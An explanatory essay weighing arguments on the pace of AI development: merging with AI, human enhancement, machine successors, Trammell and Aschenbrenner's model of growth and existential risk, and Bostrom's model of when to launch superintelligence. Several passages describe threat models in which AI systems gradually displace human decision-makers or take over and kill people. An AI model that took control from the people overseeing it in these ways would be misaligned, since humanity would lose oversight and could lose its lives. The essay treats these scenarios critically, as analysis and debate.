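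Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in faster connections, makes a similar point about the body. Describing the posture of 14 major joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂10 × 10). If Zheng and Meister are right, the mind uses only a small part of what the body can already express. The company concedes that this seems to undermine stories in which people transcend their limits through a faster connection.

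People could also merge with AI more loosely, without surgery, by supplying the goals while AI does most of the thinking. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "the merge has already started", because phones and social media feeds were shaping what people do and feel. But he also wrote that phones "control us", so a loose merger would not guarantee that the person stays in charge.

Even if merging with AI works, that is not a reason to accelerate all technology. If implants and AI both advance twice as fast, people reach each stage sooner, but implants are just as far behind AI at each one. Someone who wants people to keep up through implants should want implants to advance faster relative to AI, and slowing AI would also help.

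### Keeping people in charge

Most people who welcome AI probably never think about merging with it. They want it to cure diseases and do dull work while people decide what it is for. This arrangement would require the least change to human biology, but it may be hard to maintain.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* describes a start-up founder who said he was on the side of human interests but had put algorithms in key decision-making roles because he considered people corruptible and procedures predictable. Nick Land expects this to happen everywhere. He argues that in a modern economy means tend to displace ends, so tools built to serve people end up serving growth. Competition can cause this without any machine rebelling, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Over time, people make fewer of the decisions.

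People have resisted such pressure before, for example by requiring a doctor's signature on a prescription. These rules work when everyone has to follow them. *A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that enforcing them on everyone will become too difficult with AI. The essay favors keeping AI an obedient tool for now, but predicts that dangerous systems will become easier to build as knowledge spreads and hardware improves.

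The essay's long-term answer is to create digital people, either by scanning human brains or by building conscious minds with human values. They could copy themselves, think faster than biological people and monitor rogue AI. The author rejects the word "merge" because it implies compromising human values. The essay forecasts the first scan of a human brain down to its synapses by the mid-2030s, with a working emulation perhaps a couple of years later. Digital people would not be limited by the skull. They could also edit themselves, and the essay warns that competition might push them to discard whatever slowed them down, including their human values.

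### Making people smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but they would also consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years as an accelerationist. He and Soares have suggested that humanity stop the race to superintelligence and use biotechnology to make some people considerably more intelligent. Those people would have a better chance of working out how to build a superintelligence that does what people want, or of seeing that a clever plan to build one would fail.

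One possible method is embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation genetically test several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted IQ. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the possible gains, assuming that a good test could detect differences between a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of two embryos would then score 4.2 points above average, the best of ten 11.5 and the best of a hundred 18.8. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about seven points, and present tests detect much less variation than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Large gains would need selection over several generations or editing many genes at once.

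Selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to produce researchers, since a child selected as an embryo in 2027 would reach 25, about the age when a research career usually begins, in the early 2050s. AI is improving much faster. A child conceived in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, turns three in December 2026, and developers have already replaced GPT-4 with several generations of stronger systems. Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but nobody has shown that it can make a healthy adult more intelligent.

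Putting human enhancement first requires holding AI back for a generation, and this is the plan's weakest point. *A Path to Human Autonomy* estimates that even if a government nationalised the leading AI companies and moved their researchers to its own project, this would delay AI by "a couple of years, maybe even three". Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which would last longer if countries enforced it. If they are right that superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, even a difficult ban is worth attempting. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see the ban as giving up thirty years of AI's benefits for a modest rise in IQ.

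Smarter people would not necessarily be more careful, and some might build dangerous AI sooner. But enhancement within the human range has one advantage over building a new kind of mind, since people have long experience of how very intelligent humans behave.

### Machines as descendants

Beff does not think people should try to keep control for ever. He writes that intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to spread to the stars, and he compares the wish to keep it in human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He adds that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree.

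That is true, and humans can be glad of it, but it doesn't follow that our ancestors had a reason to help. A new species can also branch off without the older one dying out, so Beff's example supports letting new kinds of mind exist, but not letting them replace us.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton expects intelligent machines that could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he is less alarmed than many because he thinks of them as "mind children", built in humanity's likeness. The economist Robin Hanson has developed this idea furthest, without relying on Beff's claim that physics favours growth. Hanson observes that values have always changed from one generation to the next. A medieval farmer would be horrified by much of modern life, yet few people think medieval people had a right to prevent it. He considers machines that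 come out of human civilisation to be its descendants too, even if they share few of our values. Preventing such change for ever would take a power strong enough to control everyone, which he considers worse.

Children inherit much more than a culture. They are born with human bodies, feel pain and need affection, so even a rebellious generation has much in common with its parents. Machines might have none of these traits. The medieval farmer also lived out his life before the modern world arrived, whereas a rapid takeover by machines could kill people. Hanson's argument is much stronger for machines that gradually outnumber people than for machines that kill them.

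The Foundation for American Innovation essay, whose author shares much of e/acc's interest in physics, questions the purpose of the machines. They could rearrange the solar system into an enormous and intricate crystal. This would be a very unlikely state of matter, but it would be of no use to anyone, and calling the machines our descendants would not make it worth having.

### Does replacement count as survival?

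Whether a future without biological humans is a catastrophe depends partly on facts about the machines, most basically whether they are conscious. If they have no experiences, then on most views of what makes a life good, nobody benefits from the future they build, however much energy it uses. Beff's physics does not settle whether machines are conscious. *A Path to Human Autonomy* argues that similarities between brains and computers make conscious AI achievable. Even if so, people would still need a way to tell whether a particular machine was conscious before giving it control of the world.

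Conscious machines might spend their time on something that people would find worthless or cruel. Hanson asks for little agreement between their values and ours before accepting them as successors, while Yudkowsky asks for a great deal. Someone with a view between theirs might accept successors with unfamiliar tastes as long as they cared about friendship, curiosity and the suffering of others.

Consent affects whether the replacement wrongs anyone, but not how good the later world is. Biological humanity could disappear without anyone being forced if people chose over several centuries to become digital, or to have fewer children. But if a few companies built machines that killed everybody, they would have committed an enormous crime, even if the machines then lived wonderful lives. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has asked the public whether they agree to have their lives put at risk.

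*A Path to Human Autonomy* quotes the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks humanity cannot persist in its current form because every species dies out or changes into another. He may be right over millions of years, but people can accept that their distant descendants will be different and still object to being replaced within their own lifetimes.

The case for speed can depend on whether replacement by machines counts as extinction. Suppose, using invented figures, that fast development carries a 10% chance of destroying all intelligent life and a separate 30% chance of replacing humans with flourishing, conscious machines, while slow development carries a 25% chance of destroying all intelligent life and no chance of replacement. Someone who counts the machines as survivors would compare 10% with 25% and prefer fast development, while someone who counts replacement as extinction would compare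 40% with 25% and prefer slow development, even though both accept the same forecasts.

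## The economic case that growth leads to safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask how the speed of technological progress affects civilisation's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Their argument concerns how long a civilisation stays in danger and how much a rich one will pay to escape it. Unlike Beff, they don't claim that nature favours growth, and they leave aside whether machines could count as humanity's survivors.

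The paper exists in three main versions. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone at Columbia University in September 2019, and its main conclusions remain in the abstract of Aschenbrenner (2020). By December 2024 he and Trammell had replaced the model with a simpler one, in a version that the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford lists as a separate working paper. The step-by-step model and the example of a ten-year leap come from that version. The third version dates from December 2025.

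### Moving faster along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has no safety policy. A single number, A, represents the level of all technology, from engineered viruses to vaccines. A rises without limit, and the hazard rate δ depends only on A. A new level of technology may be safer or more dangerous than the last.

To find cumulative risk, X, they add up the hazard rate over levels of technology instead of over time:

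X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA, from today's level upward.

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, and dividing by it accounts for how long civilisation spends at each level of technology. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year across some range of levels. Crossing that range in 50 years adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. Crossing it in 25 years adds 0.05, because the same dangerous inventions arrive but people live with each dangerous stage for half as long.

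If progress stops, civilisation stays at the same level of technology and faces the same hazard rate for ever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Returning to an earlier level doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

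A temporary acceleration lowers X if X is finite, which makes survival more likely. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. So in this model, going faster never reduces the chance of surviving for ever, even when it raises the hazard rate for the next few decades. In slides for a January 2025 conference, the two economists noted that concern for the short term can still justify slowing technology.

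A permanent acceleration can make survival possible where it was impossible before only if technology on the faster path reaches ever larger multiples of its level on the slower path. Doubling the speed of progress is not enough. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which adds up to infinity over time. Doubling the speed halves that sum, but half of an infinite sum is still infinite. If A grows like the square of time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t², which adds up to a finite number, so survival becomes possible.

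To give a reason why the hazard rate might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add people who can pay for safety.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

In the fuller model, A is also the most that society could consume. A planner, who stands in for government, chooses the share x of possible consumption that people keep, and they give up the rest for safety. The sacrifice might be money spent on detecting pandemics, or a ban on a profitable but risky way of making something. The hazard rate is

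δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how fast technology raises risk if x stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so progress is dangerous unless policy changes. They also assume that β is greater than both α and 1.

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead hold consumption constant, x falls to a half and the hazard rate becomes 2 × (½)², or half its old level. If β were no greater than α, holding consumption constant would not reduce the hazard rate. Civilisation could then escape catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy it.

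The planner in the example discounts the future by 2% a year, so it gives little weight to people thousands of years from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that "safety is a luxury," and the planner's willingness to pay for it depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ, or about 2.8 if γ is 1.5. A family gains less from its second car than from its first, but with two cars it has more to lose if everyone dies.

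While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts making sacrifices for safety, and the hazard rate falls. This upside-down U is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and may fall once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. The curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils, because humanity may already be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to sacrifice much to prevent it.

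In the simplest version of the model, safety spending stays at zero until the hazard rate peaks. That doesn't fit the last century, when both the danger and the effort to reduce it seem to have grown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that both can rise together if the first small sacrifices for safety are extremely effective. This change does not affect the model's long-run results.

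For civilisation to have a chance of surviving for ever, the hazard rate must also fall fast enough. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, it balances consumption against safety so that

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where C is consumption and v is the discounted value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected harm from the extra risk that comes with it.

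If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so v has a ceiling too. As consumption C grows, the hazard rate δ must fall to keep the two sides equal. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard rate falls exponentially, and its sum over all future time is finite.

If γ equals 1, v keeps rising, but the hazard rate falls only about as fast as 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, so catastrophe is again certain. This happens even though the planner never makes a mistake. When γ is below 1, faster growth can also shorten civilisation's life expectancy, because the hazard rate reaches that constant level sooner.

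Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research on asset prices and labour supply that suggests γ is above 1. But this research describes people with roughly today's incomes. The survival result requires γ to stay above 1 for people who are hundreds of times richer, and nobody has observed how such people value safety.

### A ten-year leap

In the worked example, today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and technology grows by 2% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the hazard rate peaks about a century later. Cumulative risk from today onward is about 0.43, which gives civilisation a 65% chance of surviving for ever.

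Now suppose that all technology jumps ten years ahead overnight and then goes on growing at the old rate. Civilisation skips the risk of the next ten years:

ΔX = −0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt (from 0 to 10) ≈ −0.011

The chance of survival rises by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.1%, which adds 0.7 percentage points to the original 65%.

A one-off risk of about 1.1% caused by the leap itself would cancel this gain. If the leap created a 2% chance that some new invention killed everyone, the chance of survival would drop to about 64.4%, so the leap would do more harm than good. Safety measures that lowered the hazard rate by a tenth at every future date would add almost 3 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is more than the leap would add.

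The 65% figure is an illustration, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make their graph clear. Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation used the same current hazard rate, γ and discount rate, but gave a 19.3% chance of survival.

### The 2019 simulation

Aschenbrenner originally divided the economy into two parts, each with its own workers and scientists. One produced consumption goods, and the other produced safety goods, such as pollution controls, nuclear treaties and protection for laboratories. The hazard rate rose with consumption to the power of 0.4 and fell with safety goods to the power of 0.3. Doubling both therefore raised it by about 7%, so society had to keep moving people into safety work as it grew.

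Growth in this model came from population, because more people have more ideas. When Aschenbrenner raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year for thirty years, the chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%, but the hazard rate rose faster at first. He wrote that even hundreds of years later, an observer would conclude from the data that growth had increased the danger. This makes the theory very hard to test, because a long rise in risk would fit both Aschenbrenner's view and the view that growth is simply dangerous.

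He also simulated a boom that borrowed from later growth. Population grew by 2% a year for forty years and then not at all for forty, so it ended up where it would have been anyway. This time the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points, because people faced extra danger during the boom without becoming permanently richer any sooner. Faster growth improves the chance of survival only if it also makes the safer future arrive earlier.

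In another case, consumption raises risk so much more powerfully than safety goods lower it that catastrophe is inevitable. Aschenbrenner considered this "surprisingly possible", given the evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find. He set it aside partly because nothing could then secure humanity's long-run future. That is a sensible way to decide what to try, but it isn't evidence that growth will make us safe. Halting growth in such a world would bring only temporary relief, he wrote, though it might last for many generations.

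### How slow is too slow?

Under the assumptions of the 2024 version, any constant percentage rate of growth, even 0.1% a year, leaves some chance that civilisation survives for ever. Slower growth can still lower that chance. If the growth rate in the worked example halved permanently from today, civilisation would spend twice as long at each level of technology, and the planner would value the future less. Cumulative risk would at least double, to 0.86 or more, so the chance of survival would be no more than about 42%.

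Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider progress that never stops but keeps slowing down. Suppose technology grows like t^k, so that its growth rate is k/t. Civilisation can survive for ever only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

(The draft mistakenly prints α − β instead of β − α.) With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, k must be greater than 5. If k is 6, technology grows by 6% a year in year 100, 0.6% in year 1,000 and 0.06% in year 10,000, and civilisation still has a chance of avoiding catastrophe. If k is 4, catastrophe is certain, even though technology keeps improving forever.

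Progress can therefore be fatally slow even if it never stops. But this danger arises only if growth fades towards zero, and the inequality gives no reason to think that a society's growth will fade because it chooses to grow more slowly.

### When progress itself is the danger

Everything so far has treated danger as a state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the speed of development too:

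δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

This version fits Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. The exponent ζ measures how strongly the danger in a given year responds to the speed of technological progress.

Without policy, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the total risk from advancing technology by a given amount by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is ½, the risk falls by about 29%. If ζ is 1, the risk stays the same because each invention is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, as in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI and growth. If ζ is 2, the risk doubles, which might happen if laboratories ran many experiments at once and had no time to learn from one before starting the next.

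*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, overlooks this distinction. It argues that if an AI takes ten steps to develop safely, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risks. That is correct if the danger comes from the time spent on each step, but if it comes from taking the steps, finishing sooner may make no difference or make things worse.

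If only new development is dangerous, a complete halt is the safest choice because it reduces the hazard rate to zero. A halt makes catastrophe certain only if existing technology stays dangerous forever. Both kinds of danger probably exist.

Adding policy to the model strengthens the case for speed. Once the planner has started making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values in the example. Faster development is more dangerous in any given year, so the planner spends more on safety, and in the model one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is reasonable for wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates how much safety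 effort can be shared, and that their analysis is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

The higher limit also applies only after the sacrifices begin. In the worked example they begin around 2049, so the limit for an acceleration today would still be 1.

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier research for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, so there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

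Suppose civilisation must pass through one dangerous stage of technology. In this invented example, each year spent in the stage carries a 0.1% risk, and hurrying adds a risk of 2.5% divided by the number of years taken. The total risk is 2.6% if the stage takes one year, 1% if it takes five, and about 2.1% if it takes twenty. With these numbers, a society should speed up if it would take twenty years and slow down if it would take one.

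2PM nevertheless tells business leaders that risk "is outrun" and that the only safe direction is forward. Above the safest speed, people reduce risk by slowing down. Knowing whether the world is below that speed today would require estimates of both kinds of danger, and "may easily be high" is not an estimate of either.

### Technologies that do not advance together

The result in favour of speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, the hazard rate is A × s, where s = 1/(1 + t)² represents safeguards that improve with time, however fast technology advances. International treaties might work like this if negotiating them takes the same number of years regardless.

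If the level of technology, A, grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If people accelerate technology so that A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

*Faster, please!* used the December 2024 draft to argue that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", but the draft's result does not cover speeding up a single technology. An accelerationist could reply that AI may speed up every other field, including vaccines and computer security. The safeguards would still have to arrive in time for the dangers, and the paper contains no evidence on whether they would. Philip Trammell is now studying how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

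A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that most people who worry about extinction are not trying to slow growth. They want society to spend a larger share of its resources on safety at the same rate of growth, which would flatten the whole risk curve.

### Governments that fall short of the planner

The planner in the model weighs every risk correctly and acts for the whole world. Real governments have less incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because a country that does so pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2019 that actual spending on safety was therefore unlikely to be optimal.

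Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far too little to prevent catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would cut the risk by about 5% for roughly 0.06% of the world's consumption. That implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in their example.

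The 1.85% comes from Toby Ord's educated guesses, but the calculation of β depends only on the proportion by which the spending reduces risk. If β were really that high, safety would be very cheap. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the planner would have been paying for it since 1949. Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out much, including the cost of regulation, but even a hundred times as much would be only a quarter of what Shulman and Thornley propose. If Shulman and Thornley's estimate is even roughly right, real governments behave very differently from the planner.

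The case for growth can hold even if policy is bad. Suppose governments always do half of what they should, but do more as their citizens get richer. The hazard rate then depends only on the level of technology, as it did in the model without policy, and faster technological progress still cannot reduce the chance of surviving for ever. The argument can fail if safety measures depend on time instead of wealth, because slow-moving institutions may not keep up with faster technology. It can also fail if countries that fear their rivals spend their growing wealth on dangerous weapons instead of becoming more careful.

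Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. But by their own figures, changing attitudes may reduce risk more than growth does. Late in their worked example, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard rate by about 13%, while halving the rate at which people discount the future lowers it by about 43%. Growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

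### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who believe in the time of perils rarely give good reasons for it. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument available. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. The rich have an obvious reason to consume less if doing so makes them safer, but cutting consumption may do very little about a danger that comes from knowing how to engineer a virus.

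In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Thorstad with pointing out that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it strongly. They believe the 2024 model answers his objection to the earlier one. In the new formula, technology raises the hazard rate directly through A^α, even if consumption does not rise.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a version of the objection still applies. The new model still assumes that sacrifice reduces danger enough to outweigh the effect of better technology (β must be greater than α). For pandemics this seems plausible, because money can buy vaccines, better ventilation and early warning. It is less clear what a society could buy to protect itself from a hostile superintelligence. If there is nothing to buy, being richer and more willing to pay won't make anyone safer.

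In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to derive the hazard rate from more concrete assumptions. They suppose that each unit of consumption could cause a catastrophe and that society can put several safeguards around it, each of which fails independently. If each safeguard fails half the time, three will all fail only one time in eight. With the example's values for γ and growth, the hazard rate eventually falls by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% in the main model. But real safeguards can fail for the same reason. A power cut may disable several alarms at once, and an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness they share.

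### What the model implies for regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". In their model, one of the main ways growth makes people safer is by bringing about severe regulation sooner. But they oppose safety measures that are poorly targeted or that greatly slow general progress.

The worked example involves heavy regulation. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by about 1.2% a year, which would shrink it by about nine-tenths over two centuries. People still get richer because technology improves by 2% a year, but their consumption grows by only 0.8%. Under some other assumptions about risk, the planner eventually stops consumption growth and devotes all further gains to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that calls for an "end to growth" may therefore be compatible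 with their model, provided that technology keeps advancing.

They contrast this with Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which could be read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety. If that is Andreessen's view, they write, their paper does not support it.

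## The case from the lives of people now alive

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how growth affects civilisation's chance of lasting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would be best for the roughly eight billion people alive today.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the disease will eventually kill him. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Bostrom rejects the comparison some critics make between AI development and Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas 170,000 people will go on dying every day if nobody builds superintelligence. The patient may still do well to wait for a better surgeon, so timing matters too.

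A patient normally consents to surgery, though, and risks only his own life. A failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who never agreed to it, and there would be no later generations.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level that healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already enjoy. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

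(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is only the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising. Bostrom told critics that reading it as an acceptable risk would be highly misleading, because the model leaves out many things that matter. An average can also rise while nearly everyone loses. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would approve of using it.

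In the model, that massacre and a 97% chance of killing everyone are equally good. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should consider the gamble worse, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are reasons to judge the two cases differently, but they don't make the gamble attractive.

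### Choosing the moment

The decision becomes more realistic if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Let p be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that p falls at a rate of k a year. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about k × p. During that year a fraction m0 of people die, and they lose a very long life if the launch would have worked, which has a probability of 1 − p. The others get an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m1. The best moment to launch is when the gain equals the loss:

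k × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1

Solving for p gives the rule in Bostrom's appendix, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and k at 10%, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. About a fifth of the people in the model die during the wait, but life expectancy is about 900 years, compared with 700 if the launch happens immediately.

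The table applies the same formula to other cases. It gives safety progress as the percentage by which risk falls each year, so the waiting time at 10% a year is 9.4 years, slightly less than in the example.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
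| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die waiting for little benefit. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the model is to launch AI today, despite a 50% chance that everyone dies. This result depends heavily on k, and the formula doesn't establish whether waiting makes AI safer.

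The model also overstates how many people would die during a wait. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. In a population of eight billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year. His own figure for daily deaths works out to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Deaths are concentrated among the old, so most people alive today would survive a wait of ten years. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a launch point of about 7% risk, and the wait in the example grows from nine and a half years to about twenty. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age and die at a higher rate over that time.

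### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

People might want more from superintelligence than longer life, and they may not value every future year equally. Bostrom adds such preferences one at a time. The same example as before illustrates their effect, with a 50% starting risk, k at 10% and the original death rate of 2.5%.

If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait before launch rises from 9.5 to 11.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. It never falls below about 3.4 years no matter how good the new life is, because people still want to improve their chance of reaching it. When the new life is much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people dislike postponing it.

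Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year of life worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. The wait in the example then rises from 6.7 to about 8.5 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, a few slower years, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

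In this version of the model, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. Building AGI sooner can also make sense, because researchers then reach the productive period earlier and fewer people die in the meantime. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause also gives people time to learn whether the system is dangerous. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. The test barely distinguishes a system with a 10% risk, which passes 90% of the time, from one with a 20% risk, which passes 80% of the time. But a system with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time. Repeated tests can therefore catch the most dangerous systems, provided that whoever is in charge will delay the launch when a system fails.

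Part of the argument for reaching AGI quickly depends on someone pausing once it exists. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by giving up some of its lead, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks any lead today is only a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety research but probably not the year of fast progress after it. A longer pause would require rivals or governments to cooperate.

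A badly timed or designed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. If computer hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead when it ends, giving society less time to adapt. A temporary ban could also become permanent. For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

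### The old, the young and the unasked

The old and the young have conflicting interests that a single best launch date for everyone doesn't show. In the original example, someone with 10 years left should want the launch almost immediately, even at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 13 years. The real difference is larger, because healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that Bostrom hopes to give everyone. If they care only about living longer, they lose almost nothing by waiting another year.

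Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, there is more reason to hurry, because people who are ill, poor or unhappy have more to gain and less to lose. Giving priority instead to people who have not yet lived a full life, say seventy years, would favour the young and support a longer wait. He rejects this rule because very old people often want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their next year in exchange for excellent health. He adds that if medicine could restore youth, there would be even less reason to consider a life complete at seventy.

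Bostrom also assumes that the benefits reach everyone. If only a tenth of people got the treatment and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average would still be 176 years, so a launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years.

Haggstrom, who faults Bostrom for ignoring consent, accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this guess. A defender of speed could answer that a majority vote to wait would condemn some dying people who wanted to take the risk. That would be a real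 loss, but in medicine a dying patient's wish for a cure doesn't give anyone permission to endanger other people without asking them.

The decision may not be put to a vote. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make it. The two economists judge from these people's public statements and how they have lived that this group has unusually little fear of existential risk.

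### Children and the continuation of the world

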